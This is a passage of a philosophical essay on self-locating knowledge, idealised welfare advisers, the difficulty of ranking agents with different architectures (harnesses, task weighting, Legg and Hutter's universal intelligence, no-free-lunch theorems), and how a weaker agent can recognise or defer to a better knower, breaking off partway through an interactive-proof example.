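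Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he came to believe that *he* was making a mess. Learning that John Perry was making a mess would not have had the same effect unless he also believed that he was John Perry. In another example, a professor knows that a meeting starts at noon but sits in his office until he realises that it is noon *now*. In a third, two lost campers who trust the same guidebook could agree about every sentence in it and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside.

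Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines a world with two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows exactly which possible world he lives in, and so knows every proposition true there, but neither knows which of the two gods he is.

In the possible-worlds model derived from Hintikka, an agent learns by ruling out worlds. The gods have already ruled out every world except their own, so they have no propositions left to learn. If one of them found out that he was on the tallest mountain, he would know more than before without learning anything new about what the world is like. Lewis calls such knowledge *de se*, meaning "about oneself", and others call it self-locating.

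Lewis argues that the gods are not missing a proposition, even if there is a second world exactly like the first except that the two gods have swapped places. Perhaps each god doesn't know which of these worlds is his. But even if we told them, neither would know which of the two mountains in that world he was on.

Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, argue that self-locating ignorance differs from not knowing that Mary Ann Evans was George Eliot, because objective information can clear up the confusion about Eliot but cannot by itself tell someone where or who he is. An encyclopaedia would help the reader who is confused about Eliot, but not the gods, who already know everything it could contain.

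Self-locating beliefs also differ from ordinary ones in what makes them true. In an example that Lewis takes from Perry, a madman called Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Hume believed that he was Hume, and he was right. Heimson seems to believe the same thing about himself and lives in the same world, yet he is wrong. If the two men believed the same proposition about the world, both would be right or both wrong. Lewis concludes that each man ascribes to himself the *property* of being Hume, which only Hume has. Perry instead distinguishes what a person believes from the mental state in which he believes it.

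On either account, "Where am I?" is a different question for each person who asks it. An observer in a helicopter may know where every hiker in the valley is, but this does not give her the belief that a lost hiker would express by saying "I am beside Gilmore Lake." If she believed that about herself, she would be mistaken. When she shouts down the name of the lake, he learns where he is only because he can tell that she is shouting at him.

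More ordinary information often helps if the agent already has some view from where it is. Lewis discusses Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library who reads his own biography. Lingens can see the shelves in front of him. If he reads that exactly one person is looking at shelves like those, namely Rudolf Lingens on the sixth floor, he can work out who and where he is. His gain is an extension, and he could have learned his location more easily from a wall map marked "you are here".

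Lewis suspects that neither god can tell which god he is because both see every part of their world equally well. Suppose a ridge blocked part of the view from the tallest mountain and nothing blocked the view from the coldest. Both gods would know that the god with the blocked view lived on the tallest mountain. One of them would notice that he couldn't see behind the ridge, and so would know which god he was. He would see less than before, but he would know something he hadn't known then.

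### The fully informed adviser

Some ethical theories require an agent who knows what many different lives are like. On one view, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were fully informed. This view goes back to Henry Sidgwick, and Richard Brandt and Peter Railton later developed versions of it. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends such theories against several prominent critics.

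Suppose Ruth is choosing between life in a strict convent and life as a professional gambler. We might imagine an adviser who is just like Ruth but knows everything relevant about both lives. If reports and statistics can't convey what these lives are like, the adviser must experience them herself. David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that a single agent could experience every life open to a person.

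The simplest way for the adviser to experience both lives would be to live one after the other. But if she gambles first, she enters the convent remembering the casinos, so her experience differs from that of a nun who has never seen one. If she begins with the convent, she may judge gambling by its standards. In either order, the first life changes her experience of the second. Ten lives could come in 3,628,800 different orders, and we can't tell from the lives themselves which order gives the fair impression.

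To keep earlier lives from distorting her experience of later ones, the adviser could have amnesia between lives. She lives as a nun, forgets it completely, and then lives as a gambler. When she has finished, all the memories return and she compares the lives.

The distortion may return when the adviser regains her memories. The nun's peace of mind may now seem to her like mere ignorance, because she also remembers everything the nun did not know. She also remembers that the nun despised gambling and the gambler pitied nuns, and she has to give these attitudes some weight to choose between the lives. Rosati objects that people take in and assess experiences through their own particular characters, and that no neutral character is available for the adviser. Whether she remembers the convent or the casinos more favourably may depend on whether she is timid or restless.

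Sobel also points out that the sudden return of so many memories might overwhelm the adviser. This objection seems weaker, because she is idealised and we can stipulate that her mind is steadier than any human's.

The best reply is that the adviser needn't be ignorant to represent ignorance accurately. Someone who knows how a detective story ends can often work out whom a first-time reader will suspect, and an adult can remember a childhood fear of the dark without being afraid. Both do it imperfectly, but an agent with Nagel's total imaginative power would make no mistakes. Someone who knows about the casinos might understand what it is like not to know about them, even though nobody can be in both states at once. The critics would have to show that such understanding is impossible, not just that people find it difficult.

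This seems a good answer to the worry that some experiences rule out others, but a weaker one to Rosati. An adviser who understood both lives perfectly would still need some character to prefer one of them. It is also unclear why her preferences should settle what is good for Ruth if she is so unlike Ruth. Railton reduces this second problem by asking what the adviser would want her *actual* self to want. The adviser might love difficult mathematics and still not recommend it if Ruth would hate it.

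How serious the remaining problem is depends on the adviser's role. If the adviser were only a good guide to facts about Ruth's welfare that didn't depend on the adviser's responses, we could consult several advisers with different characters and look for agreement. But *Against Utilitarianism*, an online discussion that takes up Sobel's paper, points out that philosophers who appeal to idealised responses typically think that the response *makes* something valuable. On that view, if a timid adviser and a restless one both understood the two lives perfectly but gave Ruth different advice, neither would be mistaken, and no further information could decide between them.

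## Comparing agents with different architectures

Ruth's timid adviser and her restless one have different characters but the same kind of mind, so we could give them the same examination. It is much less clear how to examine a bat, a zoologist and a chess program together. Anyone who wants to say which of them knows more, or could come to know more, has to make four choices:

- where each agent ends and its tools begin
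- which tasks to include
- how much weight each task gets
- what a success or a failure shows about the agent's capacity

Any of these choices can reverse a ranking, and people often make them without noticing.

### Where the agent ends

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Each score was obtained with a different harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same whichever company made the model. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material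 it can see when it chooses a move. The foundation treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure.

If the agent is the model alone, the harness is a resource, like a notebook, and the extra 37 points are an extension. If the agent includes the harness, as Clark and Chalmers might say, the foundation tested two different agents. A common harness may not suit every model equally well, though it sounds fairer. A tailor-made harness might contain part of the solution, which we could check by trying the harness on unrelated tasks.

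Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. The researchers admit that this is awkward, since it is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. A tool can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of how well it searches.

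One proposal is to give the human subjects the same tools as the system. That removes one source of unfairness, though a tool designed for fingers and eyes may still be clumsy for a program, and vice versa. No boundary between a system and its tools is correct for every purpose. Someone who wants to use a system needs to know what it can do with all its tools, while someone who wants to know what the model itself has learned should test it with as few of them as possible.

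### Which tasks count

Test designers are human, so they tend to choose tasks that people find interesting and can at least attempt. A bat would fail any written examination, for example, even though it can catch moths in the dark far better than a zoologist can.

Tasks can also reward something other than knowledge. A hare that runs from every rustle is responding mostly to false alarms, but it may live longer than one that waits to find out which rustles are foxes. A comparison of knowers should therefore use tasks on which an agent does well by being right. Even then, it can include only a fraction of the possible questions, and any selection will favour some agents over others.

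Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, try to avoid favouritism by including every task that a computer could set. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent's score is:

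Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E

- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent.
- π is the agent, understood as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
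- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen universal computer. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

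By this measure, a very simple learner scores higher than Deep Blue, the computer that defeated Garry Kasparov at chess. The learner keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation. It takes the most promising action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Deep Blue is superb in one environment, but that environment has little weight because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe. Elsewhere, Deep Blue cannot exploit even the most obvious patterns. Legg and Hutter are unsure where humans would rank, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

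Nobody can calculate any real agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a practical test, and suggest approximating the score by trying an agent on a large random sample of environments.

The definition also leaves out how much computing an agent needs. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This fits our treatment of reach, in which an agent that needs more time may still get to the same answers. But leaving out computing needs makes the measure a poor guide to what an agent can do in a limited time.

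### How the weights decide the winner

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight on the ground that intelligent agents prefer simple hypotheses. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth, which would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

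*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging agents across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, to give simpler environments more weight. A preference for simple hypotheses is a rule for an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. Examiners who do know could reasonably care more about complicated environments, such as hospitals. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that an agent's score under this weighting depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

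Which of two agents scores higher overall can depend on how the tasks are weighted. For example, agent A might score 0.9 on one task and 0.2 on another, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.8 on the same tasks.

| Weight of first task | Weight of second task | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.325 | 0.50 |

Both agents are the same in the two rows. A leads when the first task has more than about 55% of the total weight, and B leads when it has less. Equal weights are not neutral either, because they favour B.

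In Legg and Hutter's measure, the reference machine sets the weights. An environment that takes one bit to describe on one machine might take two bits on another. Switching machines changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the program that lets one machine simulate the other. But a ten-bit change can alter a weight by a factor of about a thousand, and in the table a change of one bit for each task was enough to reverse the ranking.

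*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example of this problem. It considers AIXI, an imaginary agent that achieves the highest possible score because it plans using the same weights as the measure. Suppose AIXI would begin by pressing the left of two buttons. We can describe an environment in which pressing left first means no reward ever, and pressing right first means full reward forever. We can then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and shares the remaining 0.1% among all environments in their old proportions.

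AIXI, which still plans with the old weights, now scores at most 0.001. Any agent that presses right first scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards. The new machine can run every old program with about ten extra bits, so the theorem about switching machines still holds, but it doesn't prevent AIXI's low score. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like.

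A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural. Legg and Hutter had admitted that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be small for very capable agents if the machines were simple. However, nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried rating machines by how easily they could imitate one another, but the ratings do not converge. We could require a machine that some trusted machine can imitate with a short program, but then we would have to choose the trusted machine.

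So the measure's ranking is believable when one agent is good at a great many things and the other at almost nothing, as with the simple learner and Deep Blue. When each agent is good at things the other is bad at, as with A and B, the ranking depends on a choice that the theory leaves open.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Some people go further and conclude from the no-free-lunch theorems that no learner is better than any other. These theorems apply when every possible situation counts equally.

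*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which someone predicts each morning for three days whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, using only what happened on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one, so its error rate averaged over the eight histories is one half.

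We can see why by writing down whether each prediction is right or wrong. There are eight possible patterns of right and wrong, and for any given method, each pattern fits exactly one history. A method that expects more of the same therefore does no better on average than one that always expects a change.

The theorems imply that if one learner does better than another in some situations, it must do correspondingly worse in others. Anyone who claims that it is better overall is therefore assuming something about which situations matter or are likely.

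The No Free Lunch theorems do not imply that all learners are equally good in the world we live in. Wolpert, who published the first of them, denies in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that they recommend treating all situations as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and say that treating them this way amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In the oatmeal example, two tasty breakfasts are followed by a third in one history and not in another. If the histories are equally likely, we can't use past breakfasts to predict tomorrow's, just as we can't use earlier tosses of a fair coin to predict the next.

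It isn't enough to reply that real situations are not all equally likely, because Wolpert points out that they could be unequally likely in a way that favours the worse-looking method. His example is a scientist who tests several learning methods on unseen data and then deliberately uses the one that did worst. Hardly anybody would do this, but to show that it is a mistake we need some assumption about how past success is connected with future success.

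A similar theorem applies to searching for the best of many options. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods do equally well on average if and only if the problems are equally likely and the set of problems is closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a problem, it also contains every reshuffling of that problem's values. If the problem is to find the highest point in a landscape, the set would have to include, for every smooth hill, all the landscapes made by cutting the hill into small squares and rearranging them. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people care about are unlikely to form such a set. Real hills are mostly smooth, so a climber who keeps going uphill has an advantage over one who wanders at random.

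The most useful suggestion for comparing agents is Sterkenburg and Grünwald's distinction between two ways of describing a learner. We can treat it as a rule that goes straight from data to conclusions, which has a built-in bias that needs defending. Or we can treat it as a method that takes both data and a set of hypotheses chosen by its user, and ask how well it does relative to that set. On the second description, we can compare two agents with very different designs fairly by giving them the same data and hypotheses. This works less well for an animal such as a bat, since we don't know how to give it a hypothesis.

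### What a success or a failure shows

Even when we have agreed on the agents, the tasks and the weights, we still have only the agents' performance, meaning what they did on those tasks. We usually want to know about their competence, the underlying knowledge or ability. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* that people who compare minds with machines should take this old distinction from psychology more seriously. A person who knows the answer may misread the question, and a machine may get the right answer only because of how the question happened to be worded.

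How much we can learn from a test result depends on how often agents with and without the ability would pass. A fair test is valuable mainly because it makes failures more informative. Suppose a confusingly written test lets through 60% of agents that have the ability and 10% of those that don't. A pass multiplies the odds that an agent has the ability by 6, while a failure divides them by only 2.25. If clearer wording raises the first figure to 95% and leaves the second at 10%, a failure divides the odds by 18.

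Firestone recommends giving the machine the limits that people have, giving people the limits that the machine has, or designing a different version of the task for each. Andrew Lampinen's *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2022) is a good example. Earlier researchers had tested people and language models on sentences with one clause nested inside another, where it is easy to lose track of which verb goes with which noun. People did better on the hardest sentences, but they had received instructions and practice with feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples before the test sentences, a large model did better than the people had. He also reanalysed the human results and found signs that people might do no better than chance on the hardest sentences before practising.

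This changed the ranking, but the comparison still wasn't fair in every respect, because the model had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime. That difference matters a great deal if we want to know whether the model or a person learns grammar better, but not if we only want to know whether the model can handle nested sentences.

Researchers who study animal behaviour have worried about such mistakes for longer. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a terrier, Tony, who could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen Tony discover the trick by accident and slowly get better at it, but a visitor might have thought that Tony understood latches. In 1894 Morgan proposed the rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough.

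The canon protects us from overestimating an animal's abilities, but not from underestimating them. Applying it also requires us to rank faculties as higher and lower, which is hard to do for agents with different architectures. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers in one's head is very hard for a person but among the simplest things a computer does, while recognising a friend in a crowd is effortless for a person but was beyond computers for decades. If "lower" means simpler for that agent, we need to know how the agent works before we can apply the canon.

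In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner identifies a subtler bias, which he calls anthropofabulation. It is the habit of judging animals against an inflated picture of human thought. For example, a critic might say that a chimpanzee doesn't know what its rival can see, because it only responds to cues such as the direction of the rival's eyes. But people use the same cues. If the critic thinks people know what others see, he must either show that they do something more in such cases or accept that the chimpanzee knows too.

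Buckner has since made the same complaint about how people judge machines. We are tempted to infer from a machine's absurd error that it never understood anything, even though we put people's absurd errors down to tiredness or haste. The remedy is to test people on the same task instead of imagining how they would do. The machine may still compare badly, since its errors may be unlike any that people make.

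### Alternatives to a single score

If the weights are the problem, we could stop adding the scores together, as several researchers have proposed. Others have changed what the score measures.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the computer scientist who created the first ARC test, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which an agent turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. He argues against measuring skill itself because a developer can get almost any level of skill at a particular task by supplying enough practice or building in the solution. If two agents become equally good at a new board game, one after 20 games and the other after two million, the first is more intelligent on this account, provided that it didn't start with more relevant knowledge.

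The proviso is difficult to apply across architectures because we would have to measure how much each of the two players knew at the start, and a person's starting knowledge includes whatever evolution built into the brain. To address this, Chollet lists what people seem to have from early in life, such as the ideas of an object, a number and a goal, and designs tasks that need nothing else. That is sensible for comparing machines with people, but a creature whose basic ideas came from echoes would start at a disadvantage, however efficiently it learned. Efficiency is also different from reach. The slow player might be able to learn everything that the fast one can, and for some purposes we want to know what an agent can learn, however inefficiently.

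In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), José Hernández-Orallo prefers to describe an agent by a profile of abilities. For each ability, we arrange tasks from easy to hard and see how the agent's chance of success falls as they get harder. Its level of ability can then be defined as the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose an agent succeeds on nearly all reasoning tasks up to level 3, on half of those at level 4 and on almost none above that. It will score a higher percentage on a test of mostly easy tasks than on a test of mostly hard ones, but both tests will put its ability at level 4. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, applies a version of this method, rating tasks on 18 scales and using the profiles to predict how language models will do on new ones.

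This solves part of the weighting problem, because the mix of easy and hard tasks no longer matters. But it requires an order of difficulty that is right for every agent. An agent that did better at level 5 than at level 2 would have no definite level, which would show that the scale doesn't fit it.

Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, also propose a profile. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties based on research on humans. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Researchers would give the same tasks to an artificial system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report,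 for each faculty, the percentage of people the system outperformed.

Such a profile has no overall score, so nobody has to decide how much memory should count relative to reasoning. But each faculty still needs its own score, which combines many tasks, so researchers still have to decide how to weight those tasks. The percentage of people a system outperforms is also a poor scale for comparing agents that exceed human beings. Two systems that both outperformed everyone in the sample would get the same figure, even if one was far ahead of the other.

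In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare language models with people on 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, taken from 100 published papers and covering topics such as causes, blame and other people's intentions. They gave the experiments to 50 models, with instructions closely matched to those the original human subjects saw, and measured how closely the models' average answers tracked the human averages on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between human subjects was above 0.9. The best models reached 0.59 on text experiments, 0.58 on image experiments and 0.43 on video experiments.

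These figures measure how closely an agent's answers resemble people's, not how much the agent knows. Many of the experiments have no correct answer, such as those about who is most to blame for an accident. When there is a correct answer and most people get it wrong, an agent that got it right would resemble people less. The measure is the square of a correlation, so an agent whose ratings were the exact reverse of people's would also score a perfect 1. (Wu and colleagues separately compare the full spread of answers, which would usually expose such an agent.) We therefore can't use CogGym to determine which of two agents is the better knower, but it can help us judge whether an agent is enough like a person for human tests to mean the same thing when we give them to it.

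One could also compare agents' architectures instead of their performance. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) separates an agent's workflow, such as observing, deciding, acting and evaluating, from how it organises its knowledge. A doctor, for example, may follow the same routine with every patient while her knowledge of diseases becomes more refined. The framework may help explain why one agent succeeds where another fails, but describing two structures doesn't show which is better.

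### Whether human categories fit other minds

A profile is useful only if its categories match real divisions in the agent. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human categories may not matter for artificial systems, and that these systems already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving distances with laser pulses. They also added a category for the way language models take in text, because people can take in text only through sight, hearing or touch.

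Other animals cause similar difficulties. The taxonomy separates perception from sound production, but a bat perceives by producing sounds, so a bat with a weak shriek would perceive distant moths poorly. We could classify its sonar as perception and ignore the shriek, or count the shriek under both categories.

We can test how well a category like "memory" fits people by checking whether someone who does well on one memory test tends to do well on others. Suppose a program can repeat any stored fact but retains nothing of what happened a minute ago. It scores 1 on stored facts and 0 on recent events, so its average is 0.5, the same as that of a person who scores 0.5 on both. If we used the averages to predict how each would do on another test of stored facts, we would be about right for the person but badly wrong for the program, so memory is at least two abilities in agents like the program.

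The same test might show that some distinctions between human abilities don't apply to machines. If, across a large family of machines, those that reasoned better always planned better too, we would have little reason to score the two abilities separately for those machines. But finding such patterns requires many agents with the same general design. If an agent is the only one of its kind, we can only give it varied tasks and see how well its result on each predicts its results on the others.

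A profile of an agent's abilities based on human categories may be accurate about everything it includes and still leave out what is most unusual about the agent. We could add a heading for each unfamiliar skill we discover, but we would miss any we never thought to test.

### Ranking without a common scale

We can rank some agents without agreeing on how to weight the tasks. Suppose agent C scores 0.9 on the first of our two tasks and 0.8 on the second. C does at least as well as A on both tasks and better on one, and the same is true of C and B, so C ranks above both whatever positive weights we choose. This method gives a partial order, like Blackwell's for sources of information, and it leaves A and B unranked.

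Whether one agent can come out ahead of another in this way depends on which tasks we allow. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent ever does if we include every environment a computer could produce. For any two agents that behave differently at some point, there is an environment that leads both of them to that point, then gives full reward forever to one and nothing to the other, and another environment that does the opposite. The proof relies on environments that reward an arbitrary action, however foolish. If we include only questions with true answers about the actual world, an agent can't be penalised for being right, and a healthy adult can come out ahead of a five-year-old on every question in a long list.

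A coarser standard also makes more rankings possible. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that remembers the last two rounds of a game and another that remembers only the last one. The agent with the longer memory can learn every pattern that the other can, and some that it can't, such as that a game rewards alternating between two moves. It may do worse at first because it has more combinations to try. Either agent may therefore be ahead after ten rounds, but the one with the longer memory is clearly better if we compare what each can eventually learn. Similarly, one computable learner may be able to learn everything that another can, and more, even though there is no best computable learner.

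One agent has greater reach than another when it can reliably answer every question the other can, and at least one more. The two agents' architectures may have nothing in common. But the comparison is only informative if both agents have realistic limits on time and other resources. With unlimited time and paper, the clerk with the pencil could match any program someone gave him, and the comparison would no longer distinguish a brilliant mathematician from a patient one.

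When neither agent's reach includes the other's, we may still be able to rank them for a purpose. A ranks above B when the first task carries more than about 55% of the weight, so people who give it anywhere from 60% to 90% can agree that A is the better choice without agreeing on an exact weight. If their weights range from 40% to 70%, they won't all rank A first, but they can still say that A is better at the first task and B at the second, which is enough to decide whom to ask about each.

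## How a weaker agent can recognise a better knower

An examiner with an answer key can mark the work of someone much cleverer than herself, but it is hard to see how she could do so without one. If she could predict everything a better mathematician would conclude, and knew how reliable he was, she could adopt his conclusions and answer every question he can. So if he does know more than she does, she has to recognise this without being able to predict all his conclusions.

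### Predicting the result but not the moves

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this predicament Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and his editor told him that no one could write it.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. If its programmers could have predicted its every move, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. They couldn't, but they knew it would search for winning moves, so they could predict the outcome of a game more confidently than any single move.

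Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue and assign a probability to each move it might make next. An imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. You have the same expectations about either opponent's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that the move probably has a strength you missed, whereas you would conclude that an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

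Being hard to predict is no sign of superior knowledge, since RandomBlue's moves are just as hard to predict as a strong player's. Even a beginner can tell RandomBlue from a strong player by the results of their games. Arbital suggests that we could sometimes recognise intelligence without knowing its goal. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that its makers were good engineers. But we could do this only because we already know what makes a good cable. If the machine were better than ours in a way our engineers had never thought of, we might mistake that part for decoration.

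### Errors that nobody can predict

We can also look for predictable errors. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent epistemically efficient, relative to you and within some domain, if you cannot predict the direction of the errors in its estimates. An efficient agent need not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. Any reasoning that led you to that prediction would also be available to the agent, and it would already have corrected its estimate.

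The closest familiar case is the price of a large company's shares. Prices are often wrong, and sometimes fall sharply, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a month ahead which ones will fall by 10%. The counterpart for choices is called instrumental efficiency. An ordinary chess player should expect a modern program never to make a mistake she could recognise, though Arbital leaves open that a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move.

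An agent can be efficient relative to you without being a better knower than you. Suppose all you know about the weather is that it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance every day makes no error you can predict, but you learn nothing from him.

Two agents who disagree also cannot both be efficient relative to someone who has heard both. Suppose one says a tree is 200 years old and the other says 300. If you can't predict the direction of the first agent's error, your best estimate must be 200, and you should expect the second agent's estimate to be 100 years too high.

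A commenter on the Arbital page argues that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything, because it could predict any error that people could predict and would then correct it. This assumes that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding its own faults, which is much of what the argument is meant to show. Another commenter objects that most systems worth discussing are better than people in some ways and not in others. That seems right, so we need an account of when to rely on an agent whose errors we can sometimes predict.

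### Deferring to an expert who has doubts

To defer to an expert, in the sense that concerns philosophers here, is to let the expert's credences guide your own. The expert need not be a person. *Deference Done Right* includes objective chances and your own future credences among the candidates. According to the simplest rule, Reflection, you should adopt the expert's credences as soon as you learn what they are:

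π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q)

Here π stands for your credences, P for the expert's credences, whatever they are, and ρ for one particular set of credences the expert might have. The rule must hold for every proposition q.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why Reflection breaks down when an expert is unsure of being the expert. Suppose that one of two surgeons, Ines and Karl, has the better record, but only the hospital's archivist knows which. You think each is equally likely to have it, and you know that Ines is 90% confident that she has it and Karl is 80% confident that he does. Let "the expert" be whichever surgeon has the better record.

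| Surgeon with the better record | Your credence that it is Ines | The expert's credence that it is Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Karl | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Suppose you learn that the expert's credence that Ines is the expert is 0.9. By Reflection, yours should become 0.9 too. But only Ines has that credence, so she must be the expert, and your credence should be 1. The same conflict arises with any expert who has doubts of this kind, because learning which credences are the expert's tells you something that the expert doesn't know.

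A popular repair is to adopt the credences that the expert *would* have after learning that their current credences are the expert's. This gives the right answer here, 1. But suppose both surgeons are far too modest, and each has a credence of only 0.2 that they have the better record. You then know that the expert is always further from the truth than you are. You can still follow the repaired rule exactly, because either surgeon would become certain after learning that their credences are the expert's. The rule is therefore a poor account of deference.

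Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert when you would rather have the expert make your decisions than make them yourself. Suppose you win 1 point for naming the surgeon with the better record and lose 1 point for naming the other. If you choose, your expected gain is 0. If the archivist passes the choice to the expert and the surgeons have the confidence shown in the table, you win 1 point whichever surgeon is the expert. If the surgeons are the over-modest pair, you lose 1 point whichever is the expert. So you should let the expert choose only in the first case.

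Checking the full condition directly would be tedious because it covers every possible decision. Dorst and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust. Under this principle, if you learn that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least some number, your estimate should be at least that number too. The condition is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable scoring rule. In the table, your Brier penalty is 0.25 and the expert's is 0.01 or 0.04.

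This corrects Dorst's earlier claim that Trust, a similar principle restricted to credences in propositions, was enough. In the counterexample, you give three possibilities credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet gains 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert might have any of three sets of credences, which give the bet an expected value of 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, so the expert would always accept it. You satisfy Trust, but the bet's expected value on your own credences is −0.26, so you would prefer the expert to decline it.

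Most experts deserve trust only about some questions. In *Local trust*, a forecaster, Alice, always announces a 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% chance of rain. When she says 100% it always rains, but when she says 75% you think the real chance is 70%. You can therefore predict her error, so she is not efficient relative to you. She is still the better forecaster. Suppose that on each of six days you can take a bet that gains 1 if it rains and loses 2.6 if it doesn't. Alice says 75% on five of the days and 100% on the other, the proportion the example implies. If you decide without hearing her, you decline every time and get 0. If she decides for you, she accepts every time, and you can expect to gain 0.6 in total. If you hear her forecast and correct it, you accept only on the day she says 100% and gain 1.

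A weaker agent can sometimes improve on a stronger agent's judgement, provided she takes it into account first. But she also needs some reason to think that the stronger agent's forecasts are good, and Total Trust doesn't supply one. The usual reason is a good record of past forecasts, which anyone can check against the weather that followed.

### Checking an answer that one could not have found

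Sometimes the weaker agent can test a single answer without any record. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if we can turn one into the other just by relabelling its points. To show that two large graphs have the same structure, a powerful agent need only write down which point corresponds to which. It is much less obvious how the agent could show that they differ, because nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair.

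In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a weaker agent to recognise a better knower through conversation. The weaker agent is called the verifier, and the more powerful one is called the prover.

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover has to say which graph she started from.
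4. They repeat this 20 times, with a new toss and new labels each time.

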